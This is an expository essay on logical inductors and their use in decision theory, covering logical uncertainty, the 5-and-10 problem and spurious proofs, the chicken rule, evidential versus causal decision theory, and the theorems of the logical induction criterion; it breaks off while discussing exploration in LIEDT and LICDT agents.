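# Logical inductors as a basis for decision theory: exploration, optimism and learned counterfactuals

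## Why is it hard for an agent to ask what would happen if it acted differently?

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an account of good reasoning about facts that logic has settled but nobody has worked out yet. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. Logical inductors look useful there because an agent that is itself a computer program could use one to predict the payoff of each action, then take the action with the highest predicted payoff.

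An agent sees only the payoff of the action it takes. If it is a deterministic program, then "I take the other action" is also logically false, just as "7 is even" is, and it isn't obvious what to conclude from supposing it. Researchers encountered this difficulty in agents that reason by formal proof some years before logical inductors existed, and those agents still illustrate it most clearly.

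### Uncertainty about settled facts

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with one input wire and one output wire, and an observer who knows exactly which program it runs. They use this set-up to separate two kinds of uncertainty about the output. If the input depended on a coin toss that the observer didn't see, the uncertainty is empirical, and thinking can't remove it; someone has to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the observer hasn't done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical. The observer already has everything needed to get the answer, so thinking for longer would help. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define a logically uncertain reasoner in the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) as one that knows a programming language and a program,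 but not what the program outputs.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about arithmetic facts. It requires that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose B is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, because in logic any statement implies a true statement of arithmetic. So a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem back to I. J. Good in 1950.

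There is a serious betting argument for requiring an agent to be certain of every theorem. Someone who gives a theorem a probability of 60% should be happy to sell, for 65 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. The theorem is true in every logically possible world, so the seller is certain to lose 35 cents, and Bayesians treat a certain loss as a mark of irrationality. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, thinks this argument counts too many people as irrational. A first-year student who is still filling in the truth table for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is surely not irrational to doubt it. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, discusses a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply with the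 theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Hacking's solution, which Pettigrew develops, is to count a loss as certain only if it happens in every world that the person hasn't yet ruled out, including worlds that are in fact logically impossible.

Even when doubt about a theorem is excusable, an agent needs some way to assign it a probability in the meantime. Starting with a distribution over mathematical statements and updating it on each theorem as the proof arrives works badly, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the starting distribution doesn't contain a single correct hypothesis, and the probabilities swing back and forth as proofs come in. Logical inductors instead only have to assign probabilities from which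 no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

### The 5-and-10 problem

A program's output is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. An agent that has its own source code could, with enough thought, prove which action it will take. It would then have to make sense of "what if I did something else?" after proving that it won't.

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. Obviously it should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant write the situation as two short programs, each with access to the other's source code. The universe program, U, runs the agent and returns 5 if the agent's output is 5, and 10 if the output is 10. The agent program, A, spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

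(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

If its proof search is long enough, the agent takes the five, although an outside observer would expect it to find no proof favouring the five and so take the ten.

The problem is that in logic, "p → q" is true whenever p is false, whatever q is. So if an agent takes the five, "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true. A conditional like this is called a spurious counterfactual. It is true only because the agent doesn't take the action, but the agent uses it as information about what the action would lead to.

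This would do no harm if the agent could find such proofs only after choosing. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, lets the proof come first. Write □φ for "φ is provable". If a formal system can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, then it can prove φ outright:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The statement "if φ is provable, then φ is true" expresses a system's confidence in its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this statement only for sentences φ that it can already prove.

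Now let φ be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The spurious proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that φ has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5 as well, so the first half of φ is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, so it implies anything, including "U() = 0". The second half of φ is true.
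5. Hence, if φ has a proof, φ is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing but the two source codes, so the formal system can go through them too, and it proves □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step in the agent's reasoning is valid, and the sentence it acts on, "if I take the ten, I get nothing", is true. But that sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take the ten because it has proved the sentence. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent reached this conclusion by reasoning correctly.

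Demski and Garrabrant admit that the code is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten only by default. If the roles were swapped, the same reasoning would push the agent towards the ten. An agent that searches short proofs first and acts on whichever it finds first gets this easy case right, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs are short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe gets harder to predict. If someone replaces U with a program that provably does the same thing in a roundabout way, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

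*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent's choice can depend on the order of its search. The agent tries possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, which it knows, and keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action. Suppose it could prove that it won't take the ten. Every claim about the ten's payoff would then be provable, so the agent would keep whichever figure it tried first. If that figure were $0 and the first figure it tried for the five were $5, the agent would take the five. A proof that it won't take the ten would therefore lead it to leave the ten, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. For the two bills, ignoring ties, the paper's general result implies that the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tries for the ten is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the five. An agent that doesn't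 know its search order can't complete this argument, because it can't infer "I will find that proof before any other" from "a proof exists".

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger of spurious proofs. The agent in that post accepts proofs from an outside searcher after checking that they are valid. This check is poor protection, because a malicious searcher can give the agent a proof that is both valid and spurious.

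### Playing chicken with the universe

The standard repair came from Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, set it out for an agent in the style of updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory in which an agent picks the policy that looks best in advance. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether any given statement has a proof. It does three things, in order:

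1. If there is a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. For each action a, it finds a payoff u such that "A() = a → U() = u" has a proof.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff from step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. It looks perverse, but the agent should never have to use it. If the formal system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, it can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the ten.

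In the 5-and-10 problem, the rule prevents a spurious proof that taking the ten yields nothing. Suppose there were a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The source code of the universe also yields a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10". U() can't be both 0 and 10, so together the two proofs would show that A() is not 10. By step 1 the agent would then take the ten, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can't do that, so the spurious proof doesn't exist. Step 2 can therefore find only a payoff of 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, so the agent takes the ten.

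Benson-Tilsen showed that, for the agents with a known search order, essentially the only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs, is to try the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. This is another form of the chicken rule, because an agent that could prove it won't take the ten would assign that payoff to the ten and therefore take it.

Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfying. The agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. In some formal frameworks, "take any action that has probability 0" may only raise the probability of those actions to an infinitesimal.

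### Two kinds of expectation

An agent that uses probabilities compares expected payoffs where the proof-based agent compares provable ones. The conditional expectation of the payoff U, given the action a, is the average payoff over the cases in which the agent does take a:

E[U | A = a] = Σ u · P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a),

where the sum runs over the possible payoffs u. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of taking the action with the highest conditional expectation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the old trouble comes straight back. In a deterministic world, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent takes, and for all the others the formula comes out as 0/0.

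If the agent has a little doubt about what it will do, no action has zero probability, but its reasoning can still go wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent is damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. It counts the damage and the payment against the best action, so it takes the bad one. Its expectations are well defined, but they reflect what could make it take the action, when it needs to know what the action would cause. Demski and Garrabrant add that the spurious proof can also survive doubt. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a 5-and-10 problem can still go wrong when it reasons about the case where it does.

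A counterfactual expectation is the average payoff the agent would get if it were to take a, whether or not it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with the idea of using probabilities of conditionals here, in a letter of 1972. In the notation above, his formula is

Σ u · P(A = a > U = u),

where "p > q" means "if p were the case, q would be the case". Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of taking the action with the highest expectation of this kind, where the conditionals follow what the action causes. David Lewis wrote a version without the conditionals. It lists the hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its action, and averages the payoff of the action over them using the plain probabilities P(K), which the choice of action doesn't alter.

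Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of causal decision theory (CDT) that uses a causal graph, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent finds the node that stands for its action, cuts the links from that node's causes, sets the node to a, and traces the effects. They object that CDT is underspecified, because a detailed description of a machine contains transistors but no single node that is labeled as the agent's action.

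### Newcomb's problem

EDT and CDT agree on most everyday choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case where they disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this.

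| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, the conditional expectation is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. With these payoffs, one box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change whether the money is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that it is, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q for one box and exactly $1,000 more for both, whatever q is.

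The main argument for taking one box is that people who do end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem simply rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them concede that a person who saw the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but maintain that taking both is still the rational act once the boxes are filled. Medical cases also support their view. Suppose one underlying cause produces both an illness and a fondness for some pleasant habit. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health, so EDT can recommend it, even though it would do nothing for the illness.

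Soares and Fallenstein object to CDT on different grounds. If two identical deterministic programs play a game against each other, neither causes the other's move, but their moves logically cannot differ. CDT holds the other program's move fixed anyway. Slepnev's agent doesn't make this mistake. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction is a second run of the agent's program, so the agent can prove from the universe's source code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The chicken rule excludes proofs of any other payoff, and the agent takes one box.

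This works because the payoffs are provable. In the discussion under the post, Slepnev was reluctant to call the agent optimal in universes where some actions have no provable payoff, which he said often arise from games whose players are in different positions. An agent in such a universe has to estimate payoffs, and the natural way to do that is to learn from the payoffs of earlier choices of the same kind. A logical inductor is built to learn from such a record. But if the agent always takes the five, its record contains no evidence about the ten. Its estimate for the ten can be as absurd as zero, and no payoff it receives will ever contradict that.

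## How does a logical inductor assign probabilities to mathematical statements?

A logical inductor works like a betting market in mathematical statements. Garrabrant and colleagues treat every sentence of a formal language as a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the inductor posts a price for every share, and traders may buy or sell at that price. If a share of φ costs 75 cents on day n, the inductor gives φ a probability of 75% on that day, written P_n(φ) = 0.75.

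These prices only have to be unexploitable by traders with limited computing time, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the betting argument for logical omniscience. All the theorems about logical inductors follow from this weaker requirement alone.

### Settling the bets

The deductive process, a computable list of sentences that grows day by day, determines which shares pay out. D_n is the finite list on day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the deductive process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The inductor has access to this list, but is useful only if its prices become accurate well before the proofs arrive.

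On any day most bets are still open, so a trader's wealth depends on how they turn out. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Like the worlds in Hacking's proposal, a plausible world can assign "true" to a mathematically false sentence that D_n doesn't yet rule out.

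A trader can even profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove either one. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, although none of the shares ever pays out.

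### Traders and the criterion

Each day a trader produces an order, which lists how many shares of which sentences it buys or sells. For example, it might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The order costs $2.47 in total. Once the deductive process has settled the first two sentences, the trader is 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

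Each day, a trader outputs a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into quantities to buy and sell. The trader must be efficiently computable, which means the time it takes to write the formula for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues are open to other limits. A tighter one, such as n² steps, would give a less capable inductor that runs faster.

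The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never makes the order jump. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader whose formula jumps at 50 cents could buy at any lower price and sell at 50 cents or above, so it would trade at every price and always be right. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must do nothing at some price in between.

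Now let T_i be the trader's order on day i at the actual prices, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T_1 + … + T_n) be the value of all its holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

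The lower bound excludes a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss, since that gambler's debts have no limit in some plausible worlds. Exploitation also requires winnings with no upper bound, so a trader could take a million dollars from the inductor in its first year and the inductor would still meet the criterion if the winnings then stopped.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, gives an intuitive reason why such a weak demand achieves so much. If some efficient method can identify a pattern in logic that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use that method to exploit the market. So a logical inductor's prices must come to reflect every such pattern.

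### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist for every deductive process by giving a program that computes them. The program simulates a growing set of traders and each day picks prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

The program first gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is already down $3 in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $4 there. Only $2 is left, so the program halves the order. If the trader's earlier orders would have used up the whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, the program cancels all its further orders. The budget doesn't affect a trader whose possible losses always stay below it.

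Next, the program combines the traders into one. It can list all the efficiently computable traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off any program that overruns. Trader number k joins on day k. The program makes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget b and shrinks that copy's orders by a factor of 2^(−k−b). If B_n(k, b) is the order of that copy on day n, the combined order is

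Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · B_n(k, b).

The program can compute the infinite sum over b because budgets above a certain size no longer restrict any trader. Each copy can lose at most b dollars, or b · 2^(−k−b) after weighting. These weighted limits add up to $2 over all k and b, so the combination can never lose more than $2. If a single trader could exploit the market, the combination could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on the others.

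The remaining step is to find prices that the combination can't exploit. A simple rule raises each price by the number of shares the combination would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combination either buys a sentence for $1, sells it for nothing, or doesn't trade it, so it can't make a profit in any world.

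The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program instead uses rational prices at which the combination gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain over all days is less than $1. The combination therefore doesn't exploit these prices, so no efficiently computable trader does either.

The program finds the prices by brute force, testing each finite list of rational prices against every assignment of truth values to the sentences in the combined order. Only 50 sentences have about 10^15 assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational numbers. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

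### A trader that bets on digits of π

The sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7" should have a price of about 10 cents if nobody can predict the digit. But a program can calculate the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could work out the answer by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out in decimal. This example assumes that no efficient method predicts these digits and that one in ten of them is a 7.

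Suppose the inductor keeps pricing each new sentence of this kind at 6 cents. A trader starts with $1, buys only when the price is below 10 cents, and stakes 4% of its wealth each time. If the digit is a 7, its wealth grows by a factor of about 1.63. If not, its wealth shrinks by a factor of 0.96. After 100 bets with ten 7s among them, the trader has about $3.29. It must let each bet settle before making the next, because open bets would otherwise tie up nearly all its money. This may take an extremely long time, but the criterion has no time limit. The trader can never lose more than its original dollar, and its wealth grows without limit, so no logical inductor can keep the price at 6 cents.

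In the algorithm, the price rises because the trader can afford larger orders as it gets richer. To make this concrete, suppose the only other trader thinks 7s are rare and sells 100 × (p − 0.04) shares at a price of p dollars. The digit trader buys 100w × (0.10 − p) shares, where w is its wealth divided by the seller's. Its orders shrink smoothly to nothing as the price approaches 10 cents, as continuity requires. The two orders cancel when

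p = (0.04 + 0.10w) / (1 + w).

When the digit trader and the seller are equally wealthy, the price is 7 cents. The digit trader then buys three shares for 21 cents and gets back 30 cents on average, at the seller's expense. Once the digit trader is five times as rich as the seller, the price is 9 cents. Other traders can sell whenever the price is above 10 cents, which stops it from settling above that level.

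The general result is the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies. It concerns rules that select infinitely many sentences from a sequence, possibly with partial weights. Each rule must be efficiently computable and may use the inductor's own prices, as long as it depends on them continuously. If the proportion of true sentences tends to p under every such rule, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p. The theorem doesn't prove that the remote digits of π meet this condition. That is an assumption about π. The theorem also applies to the price of φ_n only around day n. Once the deductive process has determined a digit, the price of the sentence about it goes to 0 or 1.

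### Provable patterns and calibration

The convergence theorem guarantees that the price of every sentence φ tends to a limit, P_∞(φ). If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could repeatedly buy a share low and sell it high, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a limiting price of 1 and refutable sentences a limiting price of 0. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

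Coherence in the limit doesn't make the prices on any particular day consistent. It also isn't very impressive by itself, since a program that priced every sentence at 0 and raised a sentence to 1 when it found a proof would eventually be right about every theorem too. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of their inductors is how early the prices become reasonable.

The basic result about timing is called provability induction. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, and so on, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose that a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory can't prove this for all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, and the deductive process can prove it by running the program, though that might take until long after day n. For large enough n,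 the inductor still gives the sentence a price close to 1 by day n. The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, and it doesn't guarantee an early answer about any single sentence.

Prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences. In the example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to 1, even if the inductor has no information about which is true. The general theorem covers every linear inequality between truth values that an efficient program can generate. So if a program always chooses exactly one of two actions, the prices of the two corresponding sentences also come to add up to 1, but this constraint does not determine the individual prices.

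A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the statements it rates at 80% turn out to be true. Given a sequence of decidable sentences, one for each day, suppose an inductor prices the day's sentence between a and b on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true sentences on those days tends to a limit, that limit lies between a and b.

When the proportion doesn't converge, the guarantee is weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, with each batch entirely true or entirely false depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence, but partway through a batch of a billion true ones, the inductor's record looks very inaccurate. The theorem implies only that the record repeatedly returns to near the correct range.

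Calibration is also easy to fake, because a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can raise the average by assigning 80% to statements it knows are true. A stronger theorem rules out this kind of bias when an efficient program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the inductor has to price the next one. The average difference between price and truth value then tends to zero. The rule that selects the sentences may again depend on the prices, as long as it does so continuously.

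### Expected values

To compare actions, an agent needs expected payoffs as well as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that the theory can prove to be true of exactly one number. One example is "the output of this program on input 7", which is fixed even if nobody has run the program. For convenience, they restrict the definition to numbers between 0 and 1, but it extends to any bounded range. An agent's payoff on day n is such a variable if the agent and its environment are both programs that finish.

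The expectation of a variable X on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) · Σ P_n("X > i/n"),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. On day 4, for example, suppose the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10. They add up to 2.40, and dividing by 4 gives an expectation of 0.60.

The definition above always gives a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results might give more than 1, because early on the inductor may not have learned that X has only one value and could assign high probabilities to several incompatible ones. Expectations under the definition above converge, and in the long run the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. The theorems on timing and bias also carry over to them.

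### Prices of sentences about prices

A theory like Peano arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the inductor itself, so the inductor also has to price sentences such as "on day n, the price of φ is above 70 cents". By the introspection theorem, if an efficient program can write out a sequence of such claims, the inductor comes to price the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0 by the day they concern. The theorem needs a small margin of error, which shrinks over time, because the inductor may not be able to tell which side of 70 cents the price of φ is on when it is extremely close.

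This margin is how the inductor copes with self-reference. Fix a number p strictly between 0 and 1. For each day n, Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard device for building self-referential sentences, yields a sentence χ_n such that the theory proves

χ_n ↔ (P_n(χ_n) < p).

Each sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. By the paradox-resistance theorem, P_n(χ_n) tends to p.

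If the price of χ_n were above p by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be false, and a trader could keep making money by selling them. If it were below p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, those sentences would all be true, and a trader could keep making money by buying them. With p = 0.8, the price therefore gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to near 80%. Every χ_n still has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by calculating the price precisely enough, but traders can't predict it well enough to profit. This makes such sentences useful for triggering exploration in agents.

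Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a human version. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, you make it false, and vice versa. Your confidence is stable only when it is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

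An inductor's prices also agree with the prices it expects to set later. If f(n) is some later day that isn't too hard to compute, the current expectation of X_n and the current expectation of the later expectation become almost equal:

E_n(X_n) − E_n(E_f(n)(X_n)) → 0.

In the long run, an inductor can't price a sentence at 30 cents while its expected price for next month is 60 cents. A related theorem, called self-trust, is roughly that the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later price for φ being above 95 cents, is at least 95%.

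Self-trust doesn't guarantee that the later prices will be right about any particular sentence, and it has a deliberate exception. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. Given that the later price will be 50 cents or more, this sentence is false, so the inductor correctly gives it a conditional probability close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for such sentences by stating the theorem with gradual thresholds instead of sharp ones.

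Löb's theorem severely limits how far an agent that reasons by proof can establish that its own proofs are sound. A logical inductor can instead become confident in a formal system by extrapolation. If the system's axioms are consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1 as n increases. But the probability of the unrestricted claim "these axioms are consistent" doesn't tend to 1, because the axioms can't prove it and the inductor continues to assign some probability to its being false.

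### Slow learning and many different inductors

Almost all these results describe what happens as n goes to infinity. They don't give the day on which the good behaviour begins, and no general method could. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any ε > 0, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Then we could run two searches side by side for any sentence. One looks for a proof. The other looks for an ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is at most 1 − ε, which would show that the sentence isn't a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never tends to 1. Together, the searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do for a theory that can describe computations.

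The criterion allows any finite number of early errors. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on the 23rd day is set to zero. The same is true if the prices on the first billion days are changed. The criterion gives no guarantee to an agent that faces a decision only once, on a known day, because some logical inductors have absurd prices on that day.

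There are also many different inductors for the same deductive process. The program for computing prices can list the traders in any order, and the order affects their weights. Once a sentence has a proof or a disproof, all inductors must eventually agree about it. For an independent sentence, which the theory can neither prove nor refute, the theorems guarantee only that the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares that might all pay out.

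Another theorem shows that if the theory can't refute a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is at least C · 2^(−κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that produces the sentence. This minimum is higher for simple claims than for complicated ones, but the constant C varies between inductors. If the independent sentences represent observations, this preference for simplicity also lets an inductor learn about the physical world. Its limiting probabilities for a string of observations are, up to a constant factor, at least as high as those of a universal semimeasure, the ideal but uncomputable predictor from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction.

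No such algorithm can have every property one might want from a good reasoner. Ideally, its confidence in "every number has property F" would approach certainty as it verified F for more and more numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can do this while also keeping an open mind about unproven sentences and meeting a weak condition of coherence, and their own algorithm lacks this property. The algorithm also doesn't select which sentences to work on, so it can't concentrate its effort on the few that matter for a decision.

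### Conditional prices

An agent that follows evidential decision theory needs the probability of a payoff given an action. The price of φ given ψ is

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ),

unless the top isn't smaller than the bottom, in which case the value is 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, the plain ratio would be 1,200%.

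Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The same is true if the condition grows by another sentence each day. For example, conditioning an inductor for an empty theory on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, one by one, gives an inductor for Peano arithmetic. All the theorems about convergence, timing and calibration therefore apply to the conditional prices.

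This works as long as the new axioms are consistent with the old ones. If ψ is refutable, the theorem is still true but vacuous. Once the deductive process has refuted ψ, no plausible world remains in which ψ is true, so no trader can accumulate unlimited plausible profits and any prices satisfy the criterion.

An agent that always takes the five-dollar bill is in this position when it considers the ten. "The agent takes the ten on day n" is provably false for every n, because the agent is a program. By provability induction, the price of that sentence on day n tends to 0, and so does the price of "the agent takes the ten and gets $10". The theorems allow small errors in both prices, and because both tend to 0, those errors can make their ratio anything between 0 and 1. If the price in the denominator reaches exactly 0, the definition gives "the agent gets $10" and "the agent gets nothing"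 a conditional probability of 1 each. Garrabrant and colleagues list giving sensible answers to questions about impossible suppositions as one mark of a good reasoner, and they describe their algorithm's performance on such questions as "interesting but unclear".

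## How do LIEDT and LICDT choose actions, and why must they explore?

LIEDT and LICDT (logical-inductor evidential and causal decision theory) are the two simplest ways to turn a logical inductor into an agent. Both agents use conditional prices to predict the payoff of each action, and usually take the action with the highest prediction. Occasionally they explore, using a hard-to-predict rule to select an action regardless of its predicted payoff. Without exploration, an agent can stay wrong forever about the actions it doesn't take.

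There was some reason to hope that exploration would be unnecessary. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves without a technical property called modularity. After the proof appeared in 1994, any claim about what would follow if the theorem were false was logically valid. An agent's own action is still unsettled on the day it chooses, as Fermat's theorem was in 1993. The deductive process hasn't yet worked out what the agent will do, so the prices have to allow for every action. Garrabrant and colleagues think an inductor's beliefs while a question is still open are likely to be reasonable if the proof is slow to arrive, but they have no theorem that guarantees it. There is an argument that no such guarantee exists for an agent's beliefs about its own actions.

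### An agent that never explores

Suppose an agent faces the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills again every day. To keep payoffs between 0 and 1, let U_n = A_n/10, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The conditional expectation of the payoff uses conditional prices in the usual formula:

E_n(U_n | A_n = a) = (1/n) · Σ P_n("U_n > i/n" | A_n = a),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. The agent takes the five if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is greater than E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and takes the ten otherwise.

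Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) argues that we can't prove this agent ends up taking the ten, as we would like to, because with some logical inductors it settles on the five. The argument uses conditional contracts, which are bets that are called off if their condition turns out to be false. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents and pays $1 if the agent gets $10, on condition that the agent takes the ten. If the agent takes the five, the buyer gets the 2 cents back.

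| What happens | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the ten and gets $10 | gains 98 cents | loses 98 cents |
| Agent takes the ten and doesn't get $10 | loses 2 cents | gains 2 cents |
| Agent takes the five | nothing | nothing |

A trader can build this contract from ordinary shares by buying one share of "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" and selling 0.02 shares of "the agent takes the ten". When the conditional price is 2 cents, the sale exactly covers the cost of the purchase. If the agent takes the five, both kinds of share are worthless, so neither side owes anything.

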